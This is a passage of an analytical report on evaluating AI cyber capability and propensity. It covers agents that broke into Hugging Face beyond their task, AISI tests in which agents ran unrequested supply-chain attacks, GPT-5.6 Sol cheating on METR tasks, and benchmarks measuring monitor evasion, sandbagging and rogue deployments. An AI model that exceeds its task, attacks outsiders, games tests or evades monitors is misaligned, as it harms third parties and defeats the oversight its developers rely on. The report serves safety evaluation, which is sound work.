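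The real attack also weakens the objection that the ranges set no limit on how often a model can fail. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, most of which failed but which together gradually opened a path. The agents could also pass on what they had learned, so a failed run did not always erase the group's progress. This resembles the more dangerous case in the calculations by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, in which an agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

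Monitoring did not prevent the attack either. OpenAI's systems had raised an alert about related activity on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, the company took the compromised service offline and made repairs, but it resumed its hacking tests two days later. A range is unrealistic if it has no defenders or if its defenders respond correctly to every alarm.

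On the other reading, the attack depended on unusual circumstances. OpenAI describes it in its report as the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another. Misconfiguration also contributed to AISI's incident, since some prompts led the agent to believe it had no permitted way to solve the task. But in other runs, agents went beyond the task even when they had the instructions they needed.

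These circumstances mostly explain why the agents attacked. An impossible task doesn't make Hugging Face's systems easier to break into, and if the model had no safeguards, a criminal could get the same effort from the agents by asking for it. Only the circumstances that gave the agents access or resources matter for judging their ability.

Exposed credentials are common. One agent found 14 for Hugging Face in a single public dataset, and people also expose credentials for many other services. An attacker could also run many agents and let them share their findings. The attacker would find it harder to obtain the research model, which OpenAI kept for internal use, or to run a released model without its filters. OpenAI also let some agents use far more computing effort than its products allow. The target may have mattered too, because anyone can publish a dataset on Hugging Face, so an outsider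 starts with more ways to interact with its systems than with those of most companies.

The intrusion is also a selected case, because it attracted investigators by succeeding. OpenAI mentions that the agents also attempted attacks that failed, but its account doesn't include enough information to calculate a success rate. Neither the agents' success rate on the range, which is an easy artificial target, nor one success against a real target establishes how likely the same agents would be to break into another company.

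The disagreement also depends on what "hardened" means. Irregular found that Astra, a later model, did not succeed against "fully hardened targets", which seems to conflict with OpenAI's description of the July attack. The two statements are compatible if Hugging Face had ordinary professional defences with a few exploitable mistakes. Several hundred cooperating agents might also do better than Astra did in Irregular's tests. On present evidence, range results carry over to real networks with weaknesses of that kind, but there is much less evidence that they do so when defenders have removed the obvious weaknesses and respond quickly to alarms.

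### Tests that strong models have outgrown

Before these incidents became public, testers were already complaining that existing evaluations could no longer distinguish between strong models. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, published in July 2026, Armadin co-founder David Slater calls public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so Slater benefits if customers distrust the public tests. His agents beat every public benchmark within four weeks, but with extra training and human expertise, so their scores don't show what an ordinary model could do alone.

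AISI's results support part of the complaint. To keep its isolated challenges useful for comparing models over time, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allows on the range. Mythos Preview still solved all six of the longest challenges every time, though each would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and solved the sixth when AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can no longer estimate how long a task they can handle. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Mythos was also the first model to complete every task in CyBench, another set of hacking challenges.

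Saturation complicates the debate about whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes some sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. When both models score close to the maximum, matching scores are weak evidence of equal ability, because a considerably better model could not score much higher.

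The complaint applies less to weaker models. ExploitBench clearly separated Kimi K3 from the American models in July, and the 32-step range still separates the leading open-weight models from the best closed ones. A test that can no longer rank the strongest models may still help evaluators decide whether a new open-weight model has reached a level that worried them a year earlier.

Harder tests can still rank the strongest models. Irregular's FrontierCyber uses current commercial software and devices with no planted flaws. The model receives a goal, such as gaining a specified kind of access, and has to work out how to achieve it. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

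| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. Some of these tests covered only part of an attack, even though they used real software. Irregular had switched off one of the main protections in the browser it tested, so the flaw Astra exploited there would not have been enough for a complete attack on a normal installation.

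The difficulty labels are also poor predictors of model performance. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The labels reflect what human experts expect to be difficult, which apparently differs from what is difficult for these models. The lack of any success on Elite challenges is therefore not a reliable sign that such attacks are still far off.

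More realistic tests can be harder to contain. Slater wants evaluators to use environments that resemble real company systems, but he also says that models increasingly try to break out of test environments. AISI had given its agents open internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. After its incident, the Institute decided that evaluators must justify such access each time and that its ranges need finer control over what agents can reach. Those controls should protect outsiders, but if they block tools or information that an attacker would use, evaluators will underestimate what the model can do.

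## Ability and inclination: PropensityBench, three-factor scores and METR's time horizons

An agent does harm in a test only if it tries to and succeeds. The rate of harmful actions is therefore a product of two probabilities:

P(harm) = P(tries) × P(succeeds | tries)

An agent that does harm in 6% of its runs might try every time and usually fail, or try in 6% of runs and always succeed, so the figure measures neither ability nor propensity. In the first case, better tools could make the agent much more dangerous, and in the second, a criminal might only need to tell it to do harm. The real intrusions of 2026 are similarly ambiguous because nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders. Evaluators can hold ability constant while they measure propensity, or measure each separately and combine the results.

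### Giving every model the same dangerous tools

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) holds ability constant by giving every model simulated tools that stand in for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, self-proliferation, biosecurity and chemical security. A model that knows little virology can still choose a tool described as doing the virology for it, and the researchers record that choice. The paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses "latent" to mean a model's hidden inclination to misuse such tools, not a hidden ability.

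In each scenario, the model plays an agent with a job to finish. It has a safe tool, a forbidden tool and other tools for looking up information. The instructions state that either the safe or the forbidden tool would finish the job, and describe the harm the forbidden one would cause. The safe tool then fails every time, with an error message that attributes the failure to the software behind it. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

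If the agent doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to twelve messages of increasing pressure. The early ones come from automated systems and the last from senior executives. There are six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce computing resources, threats to replace the agent, offers of more power, and assurances that fewer people are checking its work. Each of the 979 scenarios is tested with each kind of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tests. A model's score is the percentage of tests in which it uses the forbidden tool at any point, averaged over the four domains.

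| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Up to full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
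| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The effect of the tool's name is surprising because the instructions contained the same warning under either name. When the researchers asked directly, the models answered more than 99% of the time that they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool, so ignorance of the rule does not explain the scores.

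The rise under pressure is harder to interpret because the no-pressure score covers one round of up to 12 turns, while the full-pressure score covers up to 13 rounds, which gives the agent more chances to misbehave. If GPT-4o had a 4.7% chance of using the forbidden tool in each round, independently of the others, it would have used it at least once in 46.5% of tests, almost exactly its score under full pressure. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, about half its actual score, so pressure probably did affect that model. For o3 it gives 25%, well above the actual 10.5%, which suggests that an agent that resists once tends to keep resisting. A better baseline for the full-pressure score would be 13 rounds of neutral reminders.

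The benchmark also doesn't remove every difference in ability. The forbidden tool needs no inputs, while the safe tool needs information that the agent may have to look up first. A weak model might choose the forbidden tool because that tool is easier to use, or because the model has lost track of a long set of instructions. This may partly explain why Qwen 3 8B, a small model, used the forbidden tool in 57.8% of tests without any pressure. Sehwag and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a model's score and a popular rating of general ability, but with only twelve models, a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible.

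### Whether models believe the simulation

A model may recognise that the tools are fake, especially when the safe one fails repeatedly. Its score could then be too low if it behaves well because it expects someone to be watching, or too high if it uses the forbidden tool freely because it expects no real harm. One of the six kinds of pressure is called "evaluation awareness", but it varies how much oversight the agent is told about, not whether the agent believes the situation is real.

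The objection has become more serious as models have improved. METR (2026) observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR adds that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. It also gave little weight to propensity benchmarks when it assessed AI companies in early 2026 (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

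Sehwag and colleagues suggest using real tools in isolated environments, for example in cybersecurity. This would be more convincing, but real hacking tools take skill to use, so a model might fail to cause harm because it lacked the ability. More realistic tools therefore make it harder to measure propensity separately from ability.

### A score made from three factors

A model's choices between simulated tools cannot show how much harm it could do with real ones. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, measure ability and inclination in separate tests and combine the results in a single score:

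LoC = M × C × E

M stands for misaligned motive, C for harm-enabling capability and E for monitoring evasion. Each factor has several aspects, 13 in all, which the researchers measure with 29 tasks. They convert every result to a score from 0 to 1, average the task scores within each aspect, and then average the aspect scores within each factor.

| Factor | Aspects | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
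| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, sycophancy | Choosing between an AI and an equally competent person |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyber capability, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Fixing real software faults |
| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage | Persuading a monitor to accept a false explanation |

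Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicts behaviour by running 13 models through 20 longer scenarios, each with 20 variations, for 400 cases per model. In one scenario, an agent short of memory can shut down a competing program and present this as routine maintenance. A case counts as a failure if the agent carries out the harmful action and a monitor, GPT-4.1, doesn't catch it.

Across 13 models, the correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.95. The correlation was 0.57 for individual pairs of model and scenario, where the score uses only the three aspects relevant to the scenario. The score therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in these failure rates. Some of the rest is chance, because a failure rate based on 20 cases can easily be off by ten percentage points.

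This is useful evidence that short tests of separate traits can identify which models will do worse in longer scenarios. It is weaker evidence about what models would do on their own initiative, because many of the scenarios push the agent towards the harmful aim. In one example, the instructions tell the agent to keep a hidden copy of malicious software that the user wants destroyed. An agent that obeys has shown that it will follow a harmful instruction, which would make it useful to a criminal, but it did not need a motive of its own.

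The failure rate doesn't measure ability either. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often. Huang and colleagues also lowered Qwen3.5-27B's failure rate from 32% to 25% with training aimed at its worst motives, while its average on five general benchmarks fell only from 86.2 to 85.7. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect, without changing the model, lowered the rate from 32% to 30%. Doing both lowered it to 22%.

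### Whether multiplying is justified

Huang and colleagues multiply the factors because they regard all three as necessary for a loss of control. They draw on theories of crime in which harm requires motivation, ability and weak control. Multiplying makes the whole score zero if any factor is zero, whereas adding would give a highly capable model with no harmful motives a substantial score. Their scenarios define failure in a similar way, since the agent has to attempt the action, complete it and escape detection.

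The three factor scores are averages of very different quantities, not probabilities, so multiplying them does not give the chance of a failure. One of the two curiosity tests, for example, measures how often a model asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous, which is normally a good habit. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of cases, although no model's overall score was above 0.17. Three scores of 0.5 multiply to 0.125, so a model can have a low overall score without being close to zero on any factor.

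The choice of formula can also change which model appears more dangerous. Suppose one model scores 0.4 on every factor, and a second scores 0.2 for motive, 0.9 for capability and 0.3 for evasion. The first has the higher product (0.064 against 0.054), but the second has the higher average (0.47 against 0.40). A developer who ranked them by product would prioritize the first model, even though the second could do much more damage if somebody supplied the motive.

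The method treats each factor as necessary, but it averages the scores within a factor, so strength in one component can make up for weakness in another. A model with no autonomy but perfect scores for cyber capability and for chemical, biological and nuclear threats would get 0.67 for capability, although it might be unable to act without help. The evasion score also mixes ability with inclination, because recognising a monitoring program is an ability, while deliberately doing badly on a test is at least partly a choice. The models averaged 0.71 for situational awareness but only 0.18 for sandbagging, a difference that averaging hides. The high awareness score also strengthens the suspicion that models recognise simulations.

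The correlation of 0.84 does not show that multiplying the factors is the right rule. When each factor varies only moderately between models, a product and a sum rank the models in much the same order, so a sum might predict failures just as well. A fair test would compare the product, the sum and each factor alone on the same scenarios. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not capture how the factors interact. The formula is a reasonable first guess for ranking models, but evaluators should still report the three factors separately.

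### METR's means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses a similar division without turning it into a number. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence under three headings:

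- *means*: what harmful actions the agents could take
- *motive*: whether they might attempt such actions
- *opportunity*: whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards

Means is close to capability as most of the cases above use the term, and motive is close to propensity. Opportunity differs from Huang and colleagues' third factor, evasion, because it includes the company's defences. A developer that improves its monitoring reduces the agents' opportunity even if the agents stay the same, but their evasion scores don't change because they come from a fixed set of tests.

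METR assessed agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about how the companies used agents. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. For example, they could recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

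Starting a rogue deployment is mainly a technical task, but keeping it going requires hiding from people who are looking for it. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means to start a small rogue deployment but not to make it highly robust. A single capability score would have hidden this difference by averaging engineering skill with stealth. However, METR's approach relies more on judgment, and outsiders cannot check all of it because the companies could withhold non-public information and withdraw without announcing it.

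### One model with three time horizons

METR also measures ability with time horizons. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the length of task the model would complete half the time. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that this estimate can depend heavily on how the evaluator classifies the model's behaviour, as well as on the model's ability.

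GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task prohibits. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

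| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows why the rule matters. Suppose a model attempts tasks of a certain length ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Depending on the rule, the same ten runs would put tasks of that length beyond the model's time horizon, exactly at it or well within it.

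Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure shows how well the model does the work in the permitted way, which is what an employer would want to know. But a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task without cheating, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. METR could also only count the cheating it detected, and any it missed would have raised the estimate.

Harding and Sharadin's account of capability would support discarding these runs, because looking up the answer is not an attempt to write the program. But discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the confidence interval is more than five years of full-time work. If the model cheats mostly when it can't find an honest solution, discarding those runs also removes many likely failures and makes the model look more capable than it is.

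Counting cheating as success credits the model with software work it did not do. Finding hidden source code takes skill, and an evaluator interested in hacking should record it. But a task that would take a person longer to solve does not necessarily have an answer that is harder to find, so a successful shortcut is poor evidence that the model could do 270 hours of engineering.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond existing models'. According to Transformer, a time horizon of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

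METR believes that prompts and task descriptions influence how often models cheat. A clearer prohibition on cheating could therefore change a model's measured time horizon even if its ability stayed the same.

### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

In September 2026, AISI reported on attacks that agents carried out without being asked. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, against targets outside its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. The open-source maintainers whom Astra targeted were also simulated.

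Astra's completion rate is about 4.6 times as high, but the gap could come from propensity, ability or both. If both models succeeded in 90% of their attempts, Astra would have tried in about 32% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the whole difference would be in propensity. If both had tried in a third of runs, Astra would have succeeded in about 88% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 19%, and the whole difference would be in ability. GPT-5.6 Sol could even be the better attacker, if it rarely tried but always succeeded while Astra tried constantly and usually failed.

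This last possibility is unlikely, because Astra succeeded more than twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's long hacking scenarios. If the ratio of their success rates was the same in AISI's test, Astra would still have had to attempt the attack about twice as often to produce the observed difference. That ratio is only a guess, because the tests involved different targets.

OpenAI's own results suggest the opposite about propensity. OpenAI describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Gooding reports that in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, rates of about 0.06% and 0.13%. Both are far below the rates in AISI's test. However, Astra received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials.

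Both results can be correct. OpenAI based its simulation on how its staff used its coding agent, Codex, while AISI tested how the models behaved in a hacking exercise without the usual filters. A model may respect limits during ordinary programming and exceed them when its task already involves attacking computers. Evaluators therefore have to report propensity for a particular setting, much as they have to report capability with the tools and elicitation used. To compare the models' ability, they could instruct both to attack the same simulated targets and count the successful attempts.

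## Developers' thresholds and the EU Code of Practice

Several AI developers publish capability thresholds, the levels at which they consider a model dangerous enough to need further protections, such as stricter filters or tighter security around its weights. The wording of a threshold determines what counts as evidence. A latent capability is enough to meet a threshold based on what a model "can" do, provided that testers manage to draw it out, but a threshold based on what people have already done with the model can't be met until somebody uses the capability.

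### What triggers a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set out the companies' thresholds in detail. The table sorts example thresholds from each document by what triggers them. The headings are an interpretation, since none of the companies divides its thresholds this way.

| Trigger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
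|---|---|---|---|
| An ability | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
| Help given to a person | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
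| An effect on the world | A new generation of models takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, for several months | AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research | People have used the model to accelerate AI development, and AI progress has substantially accelerated |

Thresholds based on how much a model helps someone need a baseline for what that person could do without it. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a developer from excusing a model on the grounds that rival models are just as dangerous. However, when Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model, it does consider rivals, and it may judge that the release adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and poorly protected. This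 allows danger to rise gradually, as Wallace and colleagues warned.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also describes the people receiving the help as a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model reaches the threshold if such a team could use it for work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. This is specific enough to guide a test, but the test would be hard to run. Developers therefore rely heavily on expert judgment, although experts' forecasts for the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial were far too high.

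Some thresholds also depend on access. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage the organisation using them. It applies to systems that have a moderate capacity for acting autonomously and covertly, that people rely on heavily, and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could move a model past this threshold without retraining it, by giving it more work and more permissions. Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent mentions only the model's abilities to understand its situation and to get around basic oversight.

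### Two ways to define automated AI research

Developers watch for automated AI research because it could bring all the other dangers sooner. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold into two levels. The lower was "the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work", and the higher was the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a model instead reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has substantially accelerated from historical rates as a result. The current version of the framework keeps this wording.

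Testers could check whether a model had reached Anthropic's lower level before anybody at the company used it, by giving it the assignments that a junior researcher would get, though poor elicitation might lead them to underestimate the model. Nobody could say that a model had reached Google DeepMind's level until researchers had used it and the pace of progress had changed. OpenAI's framework includes both kinds of criterion at its highest level for self-improvement, and meeting either is sufficient. The "leading indicator" is a superhuman research agent, and the "lagging indicator" is much faster progress over several months.

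Anthropic found its own wording hard to apply. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower level, but Anthropic (2026) also described ruling this out with confidence as "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it published a comprehensive rewrite of the policy. In the current version, either of two findings is enough:

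1. Its models could replace its entire research staff, at no more than five times the cost.
2. It observes or expects AI progress at double the baseline rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, and a continuation of the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The second finding requires a comparison with two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research, and the other is the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without such a contribution.

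Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Because AI progress compounds, this squares the annual gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 81-fold. More generally, a baseline gain of *g* per year becomes *g*<sup>*r*</sup> when progress is *r* times as fast.

Anthropic clarified in April that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to meet the threshold, after readers of an earlier version had thought it might be. Doubling research effort need not double progress, since experiments also take computing power and time.

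A July revision dealt with another difficult case, in which progress would have slowed to half its former rate without AI tools, but the tools double it, so it is only as fast as before. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because the slowdown and the speedup might continue to cancel out. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, and it admits that this has been hard to define.

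### Opposite verdicts on the same evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. A model that leads a quarter of this work might well be able to do an entry-level researcher's job, which was the old threshold. But the figure measures how the company used Claude, so it cannot show whether Claude could have led the other 74%.

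The evidence on the pace of progress led Anthropic to a different verdict, that it had not observed a doubling due to AI. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

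In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. From the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold annual gain instead of an 81-fold one, a difference too small to detect reliably. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

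In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main figures. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if that estimate is several times too high, their productivity had risen much more than the pace of progress.

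The word "most" matters for Anthropic's first baseline. If AI caused all of the acceleration, progress was 1.9 times as fast as it would have been without AI. If AI caused only half, and the two contributions add up, other factors alone would have raised the rate to 1.45 times its earlier level, and AI multiplied that by about 1.3. With a headline figure of 1.9, the speedup from AI could therefore be close to Anthropic's threshold or well short of it.

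On 10 November, Anthropic told the American financial regulator that the company had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had published a safety document on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the one to the regulator concerns the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

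The table shows how several thresholds apply to this evidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their thresholds for themselves, so applying them to Anthropic is only illustrative.

| Threshold | Trigger | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: models could replace the whole research staff | Ability | Not met; Anthropic does not consider Mythos 5.2 close |
| Google DeepMind: can fully automate any team's work | Ability | Probably not met; people still direct the research |
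| OpenAI's High level: as useful as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant | Help | Probably met, if staff reports are even roughly right |
| Google DeepMind: has been used to accelerate AI development | Observed effect | Probably met |
| Anthropic: doubled progress | Observed or expected effect | Met by expectation |

A model could also reach the ability threshold without any visible effect on the pace of progress. A company might train a model that could replace its researchers but keep it in storage while testing its safety. Or it might put the model to work but have no spare processors to run its experiments.

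The precautions recommended for a model depend on how it is classified. Google DeepMind recommends its third level of security for a model that has accelerated research and its fourth for one that can fully automate research. The fourth level would isolate the model's weights further and could slow the company's own work considerably.

Anthropic's plans for its threshold include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by other AI systems. Anthropic also promises an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. It isn't clear whether this promise already applies, because Anthropic reached its verdict by looking ahead to models it had not yet publicly identified.

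Crossing a capability threshold used to commit Anthropic to more than it does now. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy specified the protections that each level of capability would require to keep risk acceptable. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow if other developers don't. Anthropic does commit to delaying development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

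### When a developer cannot rule out an ability

When tests don't show whether a model has an ability, the developer has to decide which mistake it would rather risk. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on internal tests and expert assessments. The announcement did not claim that Astra had carried out any attack that the Critical level describes. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Irregular's tests, in which Astra failed against fully hardened targets, would not have established that level on their own.

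Google DeepMind builds the same idea into its "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level, which a model reaches when the company "cannot rule out" that, without further protections, the model could significantly undermine human control. Anthropic moved in this direction in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough below each threshold.

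An invented example shows how this changes the importance of elicitation. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Its test detects the ability 80% of the time when it is there, and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the remaining chance that the model has the ability is

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

If the developer accepts a risk of at most 5%, it cannot rule out the ability and has to add protections. If better elicitation lets the test detect the ability 95% of the time, the same negative result lowers the chance that the model has the ability to about 2%, and the developer can rule it out.

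A developer that adds protections only after a positive result would have done nothing in either case, and weak elicitation would have made its model look safe. Under the precautionary rule, weak elicitation leads to more protections, so a developer that wants to release its model freely has a reason to test it well. This considerable advantage depends on the developer being honest about how often its tests miss an ability. The auditing game and the experiments on models that resist training suggest that developers could easily underestimate this rate.

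The precautionary rule can also lead to unnecessary restrictions that keep a useful model from the people who defend computer networks. The designation doesn't show how capable a model is, because a model just below the threshold and one far above it could both receive it. If models keep becoming too capable for the tests to measure, developers may be unable to rule out an ability in any new model, and the designation would no longer help anyone decide which models need the most attention. Anthropic prepared for this problem when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 by committing to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

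### Results with and without safeguards

A developer can make its results easier to interpret by testing a model both with and without its safeguards. The first test estimates what a user of the product could get, and the second estimates what the model could do for someone who has removed or avoided the safeguards. Reporting only one result can be very misleading, as shown by the difference in biology between the released and retrained versions of gpt-oss.

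Google DeepMind already assesses "inherent risk", which is what a model could contribute to harm without protections, and then the "residual risk" that remains after adding them. Anthropic's risk reports similarly have to describe a model's capabilities, the protections and how well they work, and the remaining risk. The Frontier Model Forum's general taxonomy of safety evaluations also separates tests of a model's maximum capability from tests of its safeguards.

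Reporting results with and without safeguards is still not enough if the report omits how persistent the attacker was. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 40% of attempts without safeguards and 2% with them. Someone who can make 50 independent attempts without losing their account would still succeed at least once about 64% of the time. The figure with safeguards therefore needs a description of the attacker and of how quickly the developer would notice them.

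The figure without safeguards also applies to situations other than theft. Anthropic points out in its recommendations that a company's internal tools may be less restricted than its products, so employees may be able to get help that the public can't. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also running without the usual filters.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary but gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced models. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with the Code and with a Californian law on advanced AI. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

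The Code asks developers to consider three main sources of risk, which broadly match the three factors in Apollo Research's framework.

| Source of risk | Examples in the Code | How a developer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Offensive hacking, evading human oversight, self-replication, automating AI research | Tests with strong elicitation |
| Propensities | Hallucination (stating false things as fact), discriminatory bias, resisting changes to its goals | Observing what the model does when it has a choice |
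| Affordances | Access to tools and computing power, the way the developer releases the model, the number of users | Mostly by examining the deployment |

The Code's affordances include much more than the resources an agent can use. Having more users, for example, doesn't help a model complete any particular task, but it means more people might ask it for something harmful. Google DeepMind also says it considers capabilities, propensities and affordances when it looks for risks, though its thresholds mostly concern capabilities or their effects.

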